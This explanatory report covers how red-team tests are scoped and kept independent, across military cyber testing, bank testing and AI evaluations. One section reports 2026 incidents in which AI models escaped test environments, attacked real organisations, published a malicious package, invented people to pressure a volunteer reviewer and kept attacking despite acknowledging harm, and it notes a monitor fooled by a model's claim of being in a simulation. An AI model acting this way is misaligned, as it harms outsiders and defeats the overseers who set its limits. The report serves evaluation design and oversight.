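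Planners can explore such routes in a "cyber table top", a wargame that the Department of War (2026) recommends as a cheap way to scope a test. One team talks through a realistic mission, another plays hackers trying to stop it, and a third runs the exercise. OPTEVFOR encourages these games but doesn't accept them in place of a test, because nobody attacks the actual system.

OPTEVFOR also has planners ask whether the team will attack remotely, whether it may touch connected systems, and whether it will test links that don't use internet protocols, such as radio. Testers may not need to repeat earlier work on a system if neither the system nor the threat has changed. In that case, a verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable" carries forward. The programme can ask for a narrow retest of the flaws it has fixed, but a good result can't change the verdict to "Cyber Survivable". This rule is sensible because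 testing the repairs gives little evidence about the rest of the system.

### The two stages

An operational test has a cooperative stage and an adversarial stage. In the first, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers look for weaknesses openly, with full access to the system and help from the people who know it. DOT&E (2014) described it as a way to replace the attacker's reconnaissance when necessary. The testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, run automated scans and try passwords.

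The Navy's list of required documents includes network diagrams, data flows, software versions, firewall rules, and the plans and results of earlier tests. DOT&E (2016) added that testers should be able to question the system's developers before and during the test. For the emergency system, the team would want an engineer who could explain which messages the gateway accepts from a vehicle.

The second stage is the adversarial assessment, in which the team attacks while the system's normal users carry out realistic missions and its normal defenders try to stop the attack. Dispatchers would be sending out vehicles while the red team tried to cut off their location data, an attack rated as high impact in that Standard's example. The testers would record whether anyone noticed, whether the dispatchers could carry on, and how long the system took to recover, none of which they could learn from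 a list of software flaws.

DOT&E wants enough time between the stages for the programme to fix what the testers find, but not so much that the findings go out of date. The second stage is then harder for the attackers, and the owners learn more from it because it tests whether the system survives once the obvious flaws are fixed.

Full access saves the team months of work, but only if the documents are good. OPTEVFOR reports that late documents have historically been the biggest cause of delay. Some documents are badly out of date, and sometimes a supplier owns the technical details and the government never bought the right to see them. A real attacker might steal those details, so testers with "full access" in the cooperative stage can still know less than the attacker.

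### What the plan must state

The plan has to include instructions for the red team and a description, for readers, of what the result covers. Its main contents, drawn from the Navy's handbook and DOT&E's 2018 guidance, appear below with examples for the emergency system.

| Item | What the plan states | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | The system under test, the connected systems that testers may use, and anything off-limits | Hub, gateways and terminals are in; the vehicles' brakes are off-limits because an attack could injure someone |
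| Threat | Which attacker the team portrays and where that attacker starts | A foreign state's hackers, starting outside the network |
| Attack routes | The path from a first foothold to a critical part | Vehicle network to gateway to terminal |
| Objectives | The effects the team tries to cause | Dispatchers lose sight of their vehicles |
| Conditions | The users, defenders, equipment and missions involved, and any differences from real service | A normal shift, with one gateway running older software |
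| Limitations | What the test can't do, how that affects the result, and any remedy | The team can't attack the supplier, so it receives a doctored software update |

The DOT&E rule described earlier requires the threat to be advanced. The plan also lists the people, equipment and money the test needs, including attack tools the team still has to develop.

The plan fixes the objectives but lets the team choose how to reach them, a freedom often called free play. If a planned route is closed, the team can use a weakness it has just found. OPTEVFOR tells planners to base objectives on what a realistic enemy would want, not on the red team's own techniques.

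The team's abilities still influence the objectives. Under the same handbook, planners match objectives to the team's capabilities and the days available, and the red team's managers check that each one is "executable". An attack that nobody on the team can perform might therefore be dropped during planning, before anyone lists it as a limitation. DOT&E's requirement to name missing tools helps because the gap is recorded while there is still time to borrow an expert or build the tool.

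The deadlines leave time to argue about scope and access. Suppose the emergency system belonged to the Navy, was under DOT&E's oversight, and was due for testing on 1 October 2026. Planning would start by January. The Navy would brief DOT&E on the concept at least 180 days ahead, by 4 April, and deliver the final plan 60 days ahead, by 2 August. The programme's money would have to arrive by 17 August, or the Navy might cancel the test. DOT&E would get the data within 30 days of the end of each test event. DOT&E's review also makes it harder for a programme to set itself an easy test.

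### Where the attacker starts

Navy testers portray attackers who start from one of three positions. An outsider must enter through an external connection, such as the emergency system's link to the cloud. An insider is a trusted person who turns hostile, such as a dispatcher with a password. A nearsider is between the two, such as a visiting mechanic who can reach the gateway but has no account on it.

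An attacker's starting position is separate from the adversary tier, so a test report that describes the attacker only as an "advanced threat" omits where the attack started. OPTEVFOR includes this position in each finding by defining a deficiency as a weakness, or chain of weaknesses, that lets an adversary harm the mission "from a specific foothold".

The choice of position can also depend on what the testers can do. In October 2025, OPTEVFOR's red team could work only on site because it had not yet built and accredited the equipment for remote attacks. For a remote test, it had to arrange help from another certified team. If no such team were free, the programme might be tested thoroughly against insiders but only thinly against outsiders, regardless of the intelligence about the enemy.

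### White cards

A white card gives the team something it lacks the time or permission to get for itself. The organisers might give the team a password, plug its laptop into a network it has not broken into, or provide the doctored update that a real enemy would have planted at the supplier. They can also use a white card to simulate the effect of an attack. If cutting off the dispatchers' data would endanger real patients, an organiser could tell the dispatchers that their screens have gone blank and watch what they do.

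A white card changes what the result means. For an attack with two steps,

P(harm) = P(foothold) × P(harm, given the foothold).

Suppose a team has a 20% chance of getting a password in two weeks and a 90% chance of disabling the system once it has one. Without help, the team would succeed 18% of the time, and the test would usually provide no evidence about the second step. If the team were given the password through a white card, it would succeed 90% of the time, but that figure would overstate an outsider's chance of disabling the system in two weeks.

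The 90% figure is closer to the truth for a patient attacker. If such an attacker had a 20% chance of getting a password every two weeks, it would have about a 94% chance of getting one within six months, and so about an 85% chance of success overall. This supports the testers' usual defence of white cards, that a state has far more time than they do. The same card would exaggerate the danger from an impatient criminal.

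Readers can make this adjustment only if the report mentions the card. When evaluators decide how serious a weakness is, OPTEVFOR therefore has them consider what the team was given by white card. They also consider what physical barriers, credentials and knowledge an attacker would need, and whether the attack used public code or custom tools. A flaw that needs a granted administrator password should usually count for less than one that works with a default password printed in the manual.

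### Who knows about the test

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (DoD Instruction 8585.01, 2024) sets out three roles for certified red teams, with different levels of secrecy. When they test a system the department is buying, they can work openly with its owners. When they assess a live network, only selected insiders know what they are doing. When they play the enemy in a military exercise, they work with the organisers at a pace that suits the trainees.

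The selected insiders are called trusted agents. They help plan and coordinate the operation, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement before they learn anything about it. Without permission, they can't reveal when an operation starts or ends, which computers it targets, or which accounts, addresses and techniques the team uses. If they warned the defenders, the test would measure how well people look for an attack they know is coming.

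Because the test is secret, defenders who find an intruder may not know whether it is the red team or a real attacker. They might leave a real attacker in the network, or shut down a system that people need because of a test. The Pentagon deals with this through deconfliction, which means checking suspicious activity against a record of authorised tests. Red teams report their activities to the military headquarters that defends the Pentagon's networks, and US Cyber Command tracks them. Trusted agents can then find out whether an intrusion is part of the test without telling everyone defending the network.

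The rules of engagement limit what the team may do. In an exercise, the team may disrupt operations only as the organisers authorise, and it also follows Cyber Command's standing rules. Navy planners add criteria for whether a test can go ahead and agree in advance how to handle incidents.

After the operation, the red team reports the weaknesses it found, the methods it used and any effects on the mission. The network's owner has to plan repairs and reset the network. The reset includes destroying records of the red team's addresses and recognisable traces, presumably so that the defenders can't pass the next test by blocking the same addresses.

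### How European banks borrowed the method

European financial regulators use many of the same methods. In 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks' defences by attacking them with their consent. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo such "threat-led" tests, generally at least once every three years.

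The tests take place on the live systems behind a bank's important services. An outside threat intelligence provider describes the likely attackers, and the red team builds its scenarios from that description. Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test, much like the Pentagon's trusted agents. The control team can give the red team a "leg-up", equivalent to a white card, if it gets stuck.

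The active attack in the bank test lasts at least twelve weeks, compared with one or two weeks for an ordinary Pentagon test. The banks also leave most of the cooperation until the end, when attackers and defenders review the attack together. This probably makes the bank test better at showing whether defenders notice an intruder, while the Pentagon test should uncover more weaknesses per day because its team starts with the diagrams.

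### What the limits can hide

Some limits are unavoidable. A team shouldn't disable a ship's steering at sea to prove that it can, and OPTEVFOR's red team does no destructive testing. As a result, testers often observe less damage than their findings imply. But a programme can also use limits to protect its schedule or reputation, and the part of the system it excludes may be the one an enemy would attack.

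The Navy's strictest limit is to declare a component off-limits. The team then may not scan it, touch it or change it in any way until the test is over. The programme office, the owner of the equipment or a designated technical authority can do this, and only whoever made the declaration can withdraw it. There are four standard reasons:

- harm to real operations, such as an interrupted service
- death or injury
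- permanent damage to the component
- damage to its surroundings.

The authority must give its reasons in writing, and the test plan must list them. A shortage of spare parts is not a good enough reason, and the effort of reinstalling an old system shouldn't be the only one. The programme must also find another way to assess the component. These rules make it harder to exclude a component merely because testing it is inconvenient. However, the handbook lets an authority use reasons that aren't on the list, and a digitally signed email is enough.

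A milder label, "no effect/no strike", means that the team doesn't target a component or collect data on it but may still pass through it to reach others. This is much closer to how an enemy would treat an unimportant computer. If the emergency system's gateway were off-limits, the team couldn't go through it from the vehicles to the terminals, but a "no strike" label would let them.

Testing in a laboratory can hide as much as an off-limits list. A laboratory copy may be missing some of the real system's flaws or have extra ones, and operators who know they are in a laboratory may not react as they would on duty. OPTEVFOR allows laboratory tests for reasons such as danger to life or unavailable equipment, but warns that testers may then be unable to say whether the system would survive an attack.

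The programme has to compare the laboratory with the real system part by part, and the plan must record the use of the laboratory as a limitation and grade its severity. A nearly identical copy might be a "minor" limitation if a test on the real system will follow. A copy with large differences and no later test should be at least "major". OPTEVFOR formally decides whether the laboratory was good enough only after seeing the test results. The earlier comparison gives some protection against a convenient decision, since the differences are already on record.

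After the test, a scoring board checks whether the team collected all the required data and lists any departures from the plan and any further limitations. An official who reads the full record can therefore see whether the team never touched the brakes, received the update by agreement, or ran out of time.

The official still has to trust other people's judgements that a route scored 1 and not 3, that a component wasn't critical, and that a limitation was minor. Small exclusions can also add up, even when there is a good reason for each. Planners might exclude the suppliers because of legal limits, the vehicle network because of safety, and remote attacks because no team was free. For the emergency system, that would leave only one of the four routes in the Standard's table, the USB ports, which someone had already filled with epoxy.

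## What would a properly scoped AI evaluation specify?

The nearest public equivalent of the Pentagon's written test plan is an AI model's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that the developer usually publishes when it releases the model. Because the developer already has the results by then, readers can't tell whether it set the scope of its tests before or after seeing them.

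### What readers learn from system cards

Anthropic has been fairly open about which model versions its testers used and what its 2026 tests left out, such as chemical weapons for Opus 4.6, so readers can take gaps like these into account.

They learn less about what result would have counted as dangerous, so Mowshowitz had to ask what number would have changed the verdict on Mythos 5.2.

An evaluation run with "safeguards off" should also specify which safeguards were off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company had switched off its monitoring and its classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests, but had kept the models' own safety training. The "helpful-only" version that its biology experts used lacks that training too. In the cyber tests, a model could therefore have refused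 a task it was able to do.

A developer can be wrong about its own test conditions. In some cyber tests, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself, but the connection was open. Even a careful, good-faith description of those tests would have been false. Someone therefore has to check the conditions as well as write them down.

### Standards for reporting a test

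The most developed reporting standard for these tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. It addresses the complaint that many developers disclose too little about how they ran a test, what the results were, and how those results affected their judgement of the danger. Outsiders can also use the checklist to score a system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025. Those reports were published before the standard existed, so the comparison is a baseline and can't show whether developers comply with the standard.

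STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, so it gives no guidance on uplift trials or expert red teaming, which now provide the most important evidence.

Some outside testers follow their own standard. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped write the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training, though developers can refuse. It discloses which versions it received, so readers can learn what the model does as sold and what it might do if the safeguards failed.

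The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, advises developers to describe cyberattack threats by specifying the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, the attacker's capability and goals, and which vulnerabilities are in scope. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning, so developers who follow its guidance can still disagree about what counts as dangerous.

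Governments have only recently begun to agree on how to evaluate AI. A network of public bodies from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

A checklist for the finished report can't stop a developer from choosing a flattering scope after the results are in. Zhang compares specifying the attacker before a test to writing a pre-analysis plan, as medical researchers and economists do before a trial. A developer worried about revealing too much could file the plan with a government institute and publish a redacted version with the system card. Readers would then see any difference between the planned test and the reported one.

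### What each level of access can show

A plan also has to state how much access to the model the testers get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, in which testers only send requests and read the output, from grey-box and white-box access, which give testers progressively more access to the model's internal workings. These categories are broad, so the table below divides black-box access further.

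| Access | What a result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | What a user gets from the model with its safeguards on | Whether a filter hid an ability; any danger before release |
| Black-box: pre-release model, safeguards on | Whether the model would help a user once released | Whether a failure came from the model or its safeguards |
| Black-box: filters off, safety training on | How well the model's own refusals hold | What it could do if it stopped refusing |
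| Black-box: no filters or refusals | What the model can do with the prompts and tools the testers tried | Whether an attacker could get past the safeguards |
| Grey-box: testers can train the model on their own data | What an attacker might restore or add by training | What a better-funded attacker with secret data might achieve |
| White-box: full access to internal signals and training methods | Abilities that requests alone fail to reveal | Anything the testers still don't know how to find |

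Training access matters most for a model whose weights the developer will publish, because attackers can train it too.

The term "black-box" covers all the middle entries in this table, including the version without refusals. A system card that says only that outside testers had black-box access therefore omits the most important fact about their test, which is which version of the model they used.

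Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access and information. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, such as a list of safeguards, and might suit a small update. AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, and might suit a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, including full reports of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues link the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't define them in detail.

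They suggest AL3 for models whose release depends on the evaluation, among other cases. But developers run dangerous capability evaluations largely to inform release decisions, so taken literally, this criterion would put most such evaluations at AL3. The levels are more useful for describing what testers received than for deciding what they need.

The description should also state how much time testers will have. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on existing tools and can't rerun much when something breaks. With longer access, the developer may keep changing the model during testing and release a version the testers never saw. The plan should therefore specify the exact version to be tested and which later changes would require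 a new test.

Giving testers a version without refusals is a white card. It saves them weeks of searching for a way past the safeguards, but it provides no evidence that an attacker would find one. Suppose a criminal group would succeed half the time with such a version, but had only a one-in-ten chance of getting past the safeguards on the released model. Its overall chance of success would be 5%. If the developer published the weights, the group could download a copy with the refusals already removed, which would raise its chance to about 50%. The same capability result can therefore support very different decisions, depending on the results of a separate safeguard test and how the developer releases the model.

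Developers have a fair reason to limit access, because testers' accounts and computers give thieves another way in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares six types of access with seven categories of security risk, such as stolen credentials. It recommends familiar precautions, including time limits and giving testers only the access their work requires. Google supported the project, so its attention to developers' fears is unsurprising, but the precautions would also let testers see more.

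### When the tests reached real systems

In July 2026, weak boundaries endangered people outside the test. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment and then reach the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic began checking its own cyber tests two days later. It searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. In September it reported that a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, had found no others as serious.

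Irregular had built the exercises as capture-the-flag challenges against invented organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the exercise machines could reach the internet. The prompts told the models that the machines had no internet access, and didn't specify which systems were in scope.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model broke into a company's system and stopped when it concluded that the system was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same record, the model usually continued the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't.

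The UK institute's case differed because its testers had deliberately switched on internet access, to give the models what a capable attacker would have. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

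In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it, who refused. One agent also left messages that later agents found and used, so runs that the testers had treated as separate were not. The institute found no resulting harm, but conceded that several cases had come close.

#### A bad set-up or a bad model?

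Operational failures and the models' own behaviour both contributed to Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned selectively in favour of continuing and had acted recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

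In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. But UK AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

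### Which defence rules would have helped?

A defence-style list of boundaries would have required someone to write down which machines the models could attack. Planners normally check who owns a target before listing it, so this might also have revealed that a real company had the same name as the invented one.

A boundary is more reliable when it is worded as an instruction to the model than as a description of the test. If a prompt says "You have no internet access" and this is false, a model can reason that everything it reaches must be part of the exercise. "Do not use the internet" remains clear even when the connection is open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to word boundaries as instructions and to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt.

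Checking the range before the test would have helped even more. Someone could have found the internet connection within a minute by trying to open a public website from an exercise machine. Anthropic's new rules require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. The second check matters because a model is more likely to look for an illegitimate way to finish when no legitimate one exists.

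Deconfliction would have helped less than it does in defence, because it depends on testers reporting their activity. Anthropic didn't know that its models were online, so it had nothing to report. The UK institute knew, but its agent used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, so a list of the institute's addresses would not have identified the agent. A published emergency contact would still be worthwhile, because a victim who suspected an AI test could use it to check. However, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report hadn't noticed the intrusion.

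Deconfliction also can't provide consent. The volunteer reviewing code had not agreed to any test, whereas the owner of a military network agrees to a red-team attack or reports to someone who does.

Defence rules for stopping a test rely on someone on the team being able to call the organisers. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to stop. Testers should give an agent a command that ends the run and alerts a person, and check beforehand that the command works.

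Other defence rules work only if the red team obeys them. For example, nothing physically prevents the team from attacking a computer labelled "no strike". Human testers who break the rules could lose their jobs or certificates, or get a criminal record, and most would notice that they had left the exercise if they were inventing people to deceive a stranger.

Written rules influence models, but unevenly. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 was harder to deter, and in a simulation of a faulty exercise it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Even 30% would be an extraordinarily high rate of misconduct for a certified human red team.

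Testers therefore have to enforce the boundary with technical controls and treat the instructions as an extra safeguard. Anthropic now wants cyber tests to run without internet access by default, with a monitor that is given the scope and ends any run that goes outside it. The monitor shouldn't rely on the model's account of where it is, because network traffic records are more reliable evidence. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the exercise was a simulation.

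According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It had resumed most of its work by 1 October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. These changes reduce the danger but narrow what some tests can show. A test that confines a model to stored web pages can't show everything the model might do on the live internet, and the plan should list that as a limitation. OpenAI's case shows that even a sealed environment can have a flaw, so testers need to keep watching the boundary after they have checked it.

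### A test plan for a gang of five

The plan below applies these lessons to Zhang's five-person criminal group. It keeps the cautious S3 grade for skill with AI but lowers the infrastructure grade to I2. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can this gang use the model to break into a medium-sized company and copy its customer records within a week, and could it do so without AI? |
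| Threat actor | [S3, P2, C2, I2, F3, T2], starting outside the company's network with no password |
| Model | One named pre-release version. White card: the testers receive it with filters and refusals removed |
| People | 24 teams of five volunteers who know basic hacking concepts but couldn't plan the attack alone. Chance decides which 12 teams get the model; the other 12 get web search and the same hacking tools |
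| Effort | Seven days, with up to $10,000 of model use per team and no limit on attempts. The model also makes 100 attempts alone, with 50 million tokens each |
| Target | An invented company on a sealed network, with staff defending it. Planners check its name against real companies, and a separate team confirms that the task has a solution |
| Boundaries | The model may attack only the listed machines, and gets stored copies of tools and web pages. Volunteers search the live web on separate computers. Real people and real accounts are off-limits |
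| Stopping | Software blocks any attempt to leave the network and ends the run. A person watches the traffic. Volunteers and the model can both call a halt |
| Dangerous result | At least four teams with the model succeed, and at least three more than without it; or the model succeeds alone even once |
| Reassuring result | No team with the model succeeds, and neither does the model alone. For anything in between, organisers recruit more teams |
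| Left out | Deceiving real employees, further training of the model, help from a hired specialist, and attacks lasting more than a week |
| Claim a reassuring result supports | Under these conditions, a gang like this would succeed less than about 22% of the time, even with the refusals removed |
| Claims it doesn't support | That the safeguards work; that a more skilled or patient group would fail; that the model couldn't help the gang with fraud; that better software around the same model wouldn't change the result |

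The 22% figure is the highest success rate compatible with twelve failures out of twelve at 95% confidence, which is not very reassuring. To lower it to 5%, organisers would need 59 teams with the model, all of which failed. That would take 295 volunteers for that half of the trial alone. The model's solo attempts are much easier to repeat, and a hundred failures would put its success rate below about 3%, but that would be little evidence of what five people could do with its help.

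The plan would probably catch a large effect. If the model raised the gang's chance of success from zero to 50%, at least four of the twelve teams would succeed about 93% of the time. If it raised the chance to only 25%, four or more would succeed about 35% of the time, and the most likely outcome would be a few successes and a request for more teams. A developer that doesn't want to pay for more teams should report the result as inconclusive.

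If the teams without the model do nearly as well as those with it, the company was too easy to attack and the trial can't measure uplift. Organisers could find this out with little effort by having two or three teams attack the target beforehand.

A safeguard test needs its own plan. The plan could assume the same gang and deadline, but evaluators would give the volunteers the released model with every filter on and count how often it gave them useful help.

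### Does a fixed scope miss unforeseen dangers?

A plan like this finds only the dangers its designers thought of. The UK institute set out to compare two practice networks, and its most alarming discovery was that an agent would deceive strangers. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing didn't cover what happened in its incidents. It had never run a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

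Free play answers part of this objection. The gang's test plan fixes the goal and the boundaries but not the method, so an unexpected route to the customer records would still count. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) recommended standards of this kind, which specify the outcome to test for but not the technique, because rigid methods can quickly become obsolete.

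But testers who pursue a fixed goal, even with a free choice of methods, won't discover a kind of harm that nobody has considered. They also need some time without a goal, perhaps a fifth of the total, to follow up anything strange. They should do this behind the same barriers, since a model is most likely to do something unexpected while they are exploring.

Exploration also needs different rules of evidence. One confirmed discovery shows that a danger exists, but finding nothing shows very little, because nobody can estimate how likely an open-ended search was to find an unknown problem. Testers who run many checks are also likely to get a false alarm. If they run 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. They should confirm a suspicious result in a new test and write the plan for that test before running it.

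Both organisations did something like this after their incidents. Anthropic added a faulty exercise with no permitted solution to its tests before release, and the UK institute's researchers rebuilt their evaluation as a simulation to study the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that it is in a simulation. A test plan could include a standing instruction to report harmful behaviour whether or not it bears on the original question.

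A developer can easily cut open exploration when a release date approaches, and could also steer it away from awkward subjects. Ee and colleagues wanted outside testers to have enough authority to decide the methods and scope.

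## What keeps a defence red team independent, and when has that failed?

A red team that can choose its own methods may still rely on the organisation it tests for funding and future assignments. Its independence depends on who chooses the team, pays for the work, approves the plan and receives the findings. If the organisation being tested controls all four, the exercise is in effect a self-test.

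The US military divides these powers differently for new systems and for networks already in use.

| Power | Operational test of a new system | Red team attack on a working network or in an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the team | Usually the military service's own test agency, from certified teams | The client can often book a team directly; DOT&E arranges some |
| Paying | The programme under test | The service that owns the team; DOT&E pays for some operations |
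| Approving the plan | DOT&E, for programmes it oversees | The official responsible for the network, or the exercise's organisers |
| Receiving the findings | DOT&E, which reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress | The network's owner first, then Cyber Command and others |

### The law behind the test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. Under Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and solely on fitness for the job. The President can dismiss the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

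The Director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director can give the Secretary an opinion without anyone else's approval. This access was stronger until 1993, when Congress struck out a sentence under which the Director reported to the Secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval", according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. The Director only advises on developmental testing, so the office doesn't judge a system it helped to debug.

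The services must send the Director the results of all their operational tests. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, a summary of the statute, the Director also has access to test records and data, reports to Congress by 31 January each year, and must have enough staff and funding.

A companion law, which PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* summarises, limits the contractor's role in testing. Contractor employees who worked on a system can't run its operational tests. Contractors who helped build it generally can't advise on the testing without a written waiver, which the inspector general reviews. DOT&E can consider a contractor's own test results, but not as a substitute for a government test.

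The same law makes the programme pay for its own test. This gives the programme little leverage over the tester, because it can't choose a friendlier one, and a major programme needs the test before it can go into full production. It also can't weaken the test by supplying too few units, since the Director sets the number for major programmes. The programme does, however, help to design the test, because planners rely on its documents and engineers.

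DOT&E has no veto over the final decision. The Pentagon can put a system into service before the Director has reported on it, but the Director must then send the report as soon as possible.

### What a red team's certificate covers

No comparable statute protects the team that carries out the attack. Its position depends mostly on the 2024 Department of Defense instruction, which officials can rewrite without asking Congress. A service or agency nominates one of its own units for accreditation. The NSA evaluates whether the unit can imitate enemy hackers without endangering the Pentagon's networks, then makes a recommendation to Cyber Command, which decides. The Pentagon's chief information officer settles disputes.

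This stops a service from approving its own team, but both checks are about skill and safety. The service still funds the team, sets its chain of command and can send it against the service's own networks. The instruction doesn't require the team to come from another service, so an Army team may have to report findings that embarrass an Army commander. The certificate isn't a reliable guide to skill either, since DOT&E found in 2019 that it couldn't use several certified teams effectively.

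Whoever requests the attack must send the red team's reports to the chief information officer's staff, and Cyber Command helps track each finding until someone resolves it. A requester who follows the rules therefore can't hide an embarrassing report, but everyone who must receive it works within the Pentagon.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a $250 million war game called Millennium Challenge, using computer simulations and more than 13,500 troops. The scenario was set in the Gulf in 2007. The "Blue" side used the command's new concepts, chiefly "rapid decisive operations", against a "Red" force commanded by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. His job was to think like the enemy, as a red team does, though he led an imaginary army rather than a team of hackers. Before the game, the command's head, General Kernan, said that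 "this is free play" and that Red could win, according to War on the Rocks.

In the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper listed the limits on his Red force and graded how much each one damaged the results. Red had planned to lay mines and fire on arriving American ships, but the controllers let Blue get into position unopposed before the game began. Red also couldn't start a major attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because the organisers lacked the staff for a full night shift.

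Red then struck first, with a combined air, sea and missile attack on Blue's fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they based the number on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

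On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Controllers had Red's air defences switch on their radars to "absorb" the expected Blue strikes. In August they told Red to surrender two of four islands because Blue couldn't muster enough force to take all four. When Blue failed to find Red's commander, the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

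Kernan defended the game at a Pentagon briefing that September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He described it as an experiment to examine ideas, and argued that no opposing force can be completely free of constraints. He pointed out that live units, unlike simulated ones, aren't easy to reset. The organisers also had some ships, aircraft and troops for only a short time, because the services needed them for operations after the September 11 attacks.

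If Red wins in the first week, it makes sense for the organisers to bring the fleet back so that thousands of troops don't waste the next two. But restarting doesn't make the later results evidence that Blue's concepts work against an enemy who can choose what to do. Kernan did hold back some of the concepts, including effects-based operations, which he thought needed more work. Even so, U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the game its "most extensive and realistic assessment" to date, while conceding that the organisers had scripted the ending and ensured a Blue victory.

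The red team lost its power to control the plan. Joint Forces Command, which was promoting the concepts, also ran the game and decided which ships each side had sunk. Van Riper could object but couldn't overrule anyone, and by his account he quit midway. His criticisms reached the public through the *Army Times*, but his report stayed secret for more than twenty years. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it.

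### The guards who saw the test

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. The Department of Energy owns it, contractors guard it, and officials test the guards by staging mock attacks.

On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four such attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) established that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before, and called the results "tainted".

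Inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described cheating going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had told guards which building and even which wall the attackers would target. Guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that register a simulated gunshot, so that nobody could "kill" them. Extra armed guards had stood by to join in.

The two guards denied that the preview had affected their actions. Two employees of the security contractor, Wackenhut, denied leaking anything. They said Wackenhut trained guards to defend the site's weakest points, which testers also tended to attack, so a colleague might mistake the training for a leak. The inspectors found the witnesses credible but had no documents to support the older allegations. Those allegations are therefore probably true, but less certain than the 2003 preview, which is well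 established.

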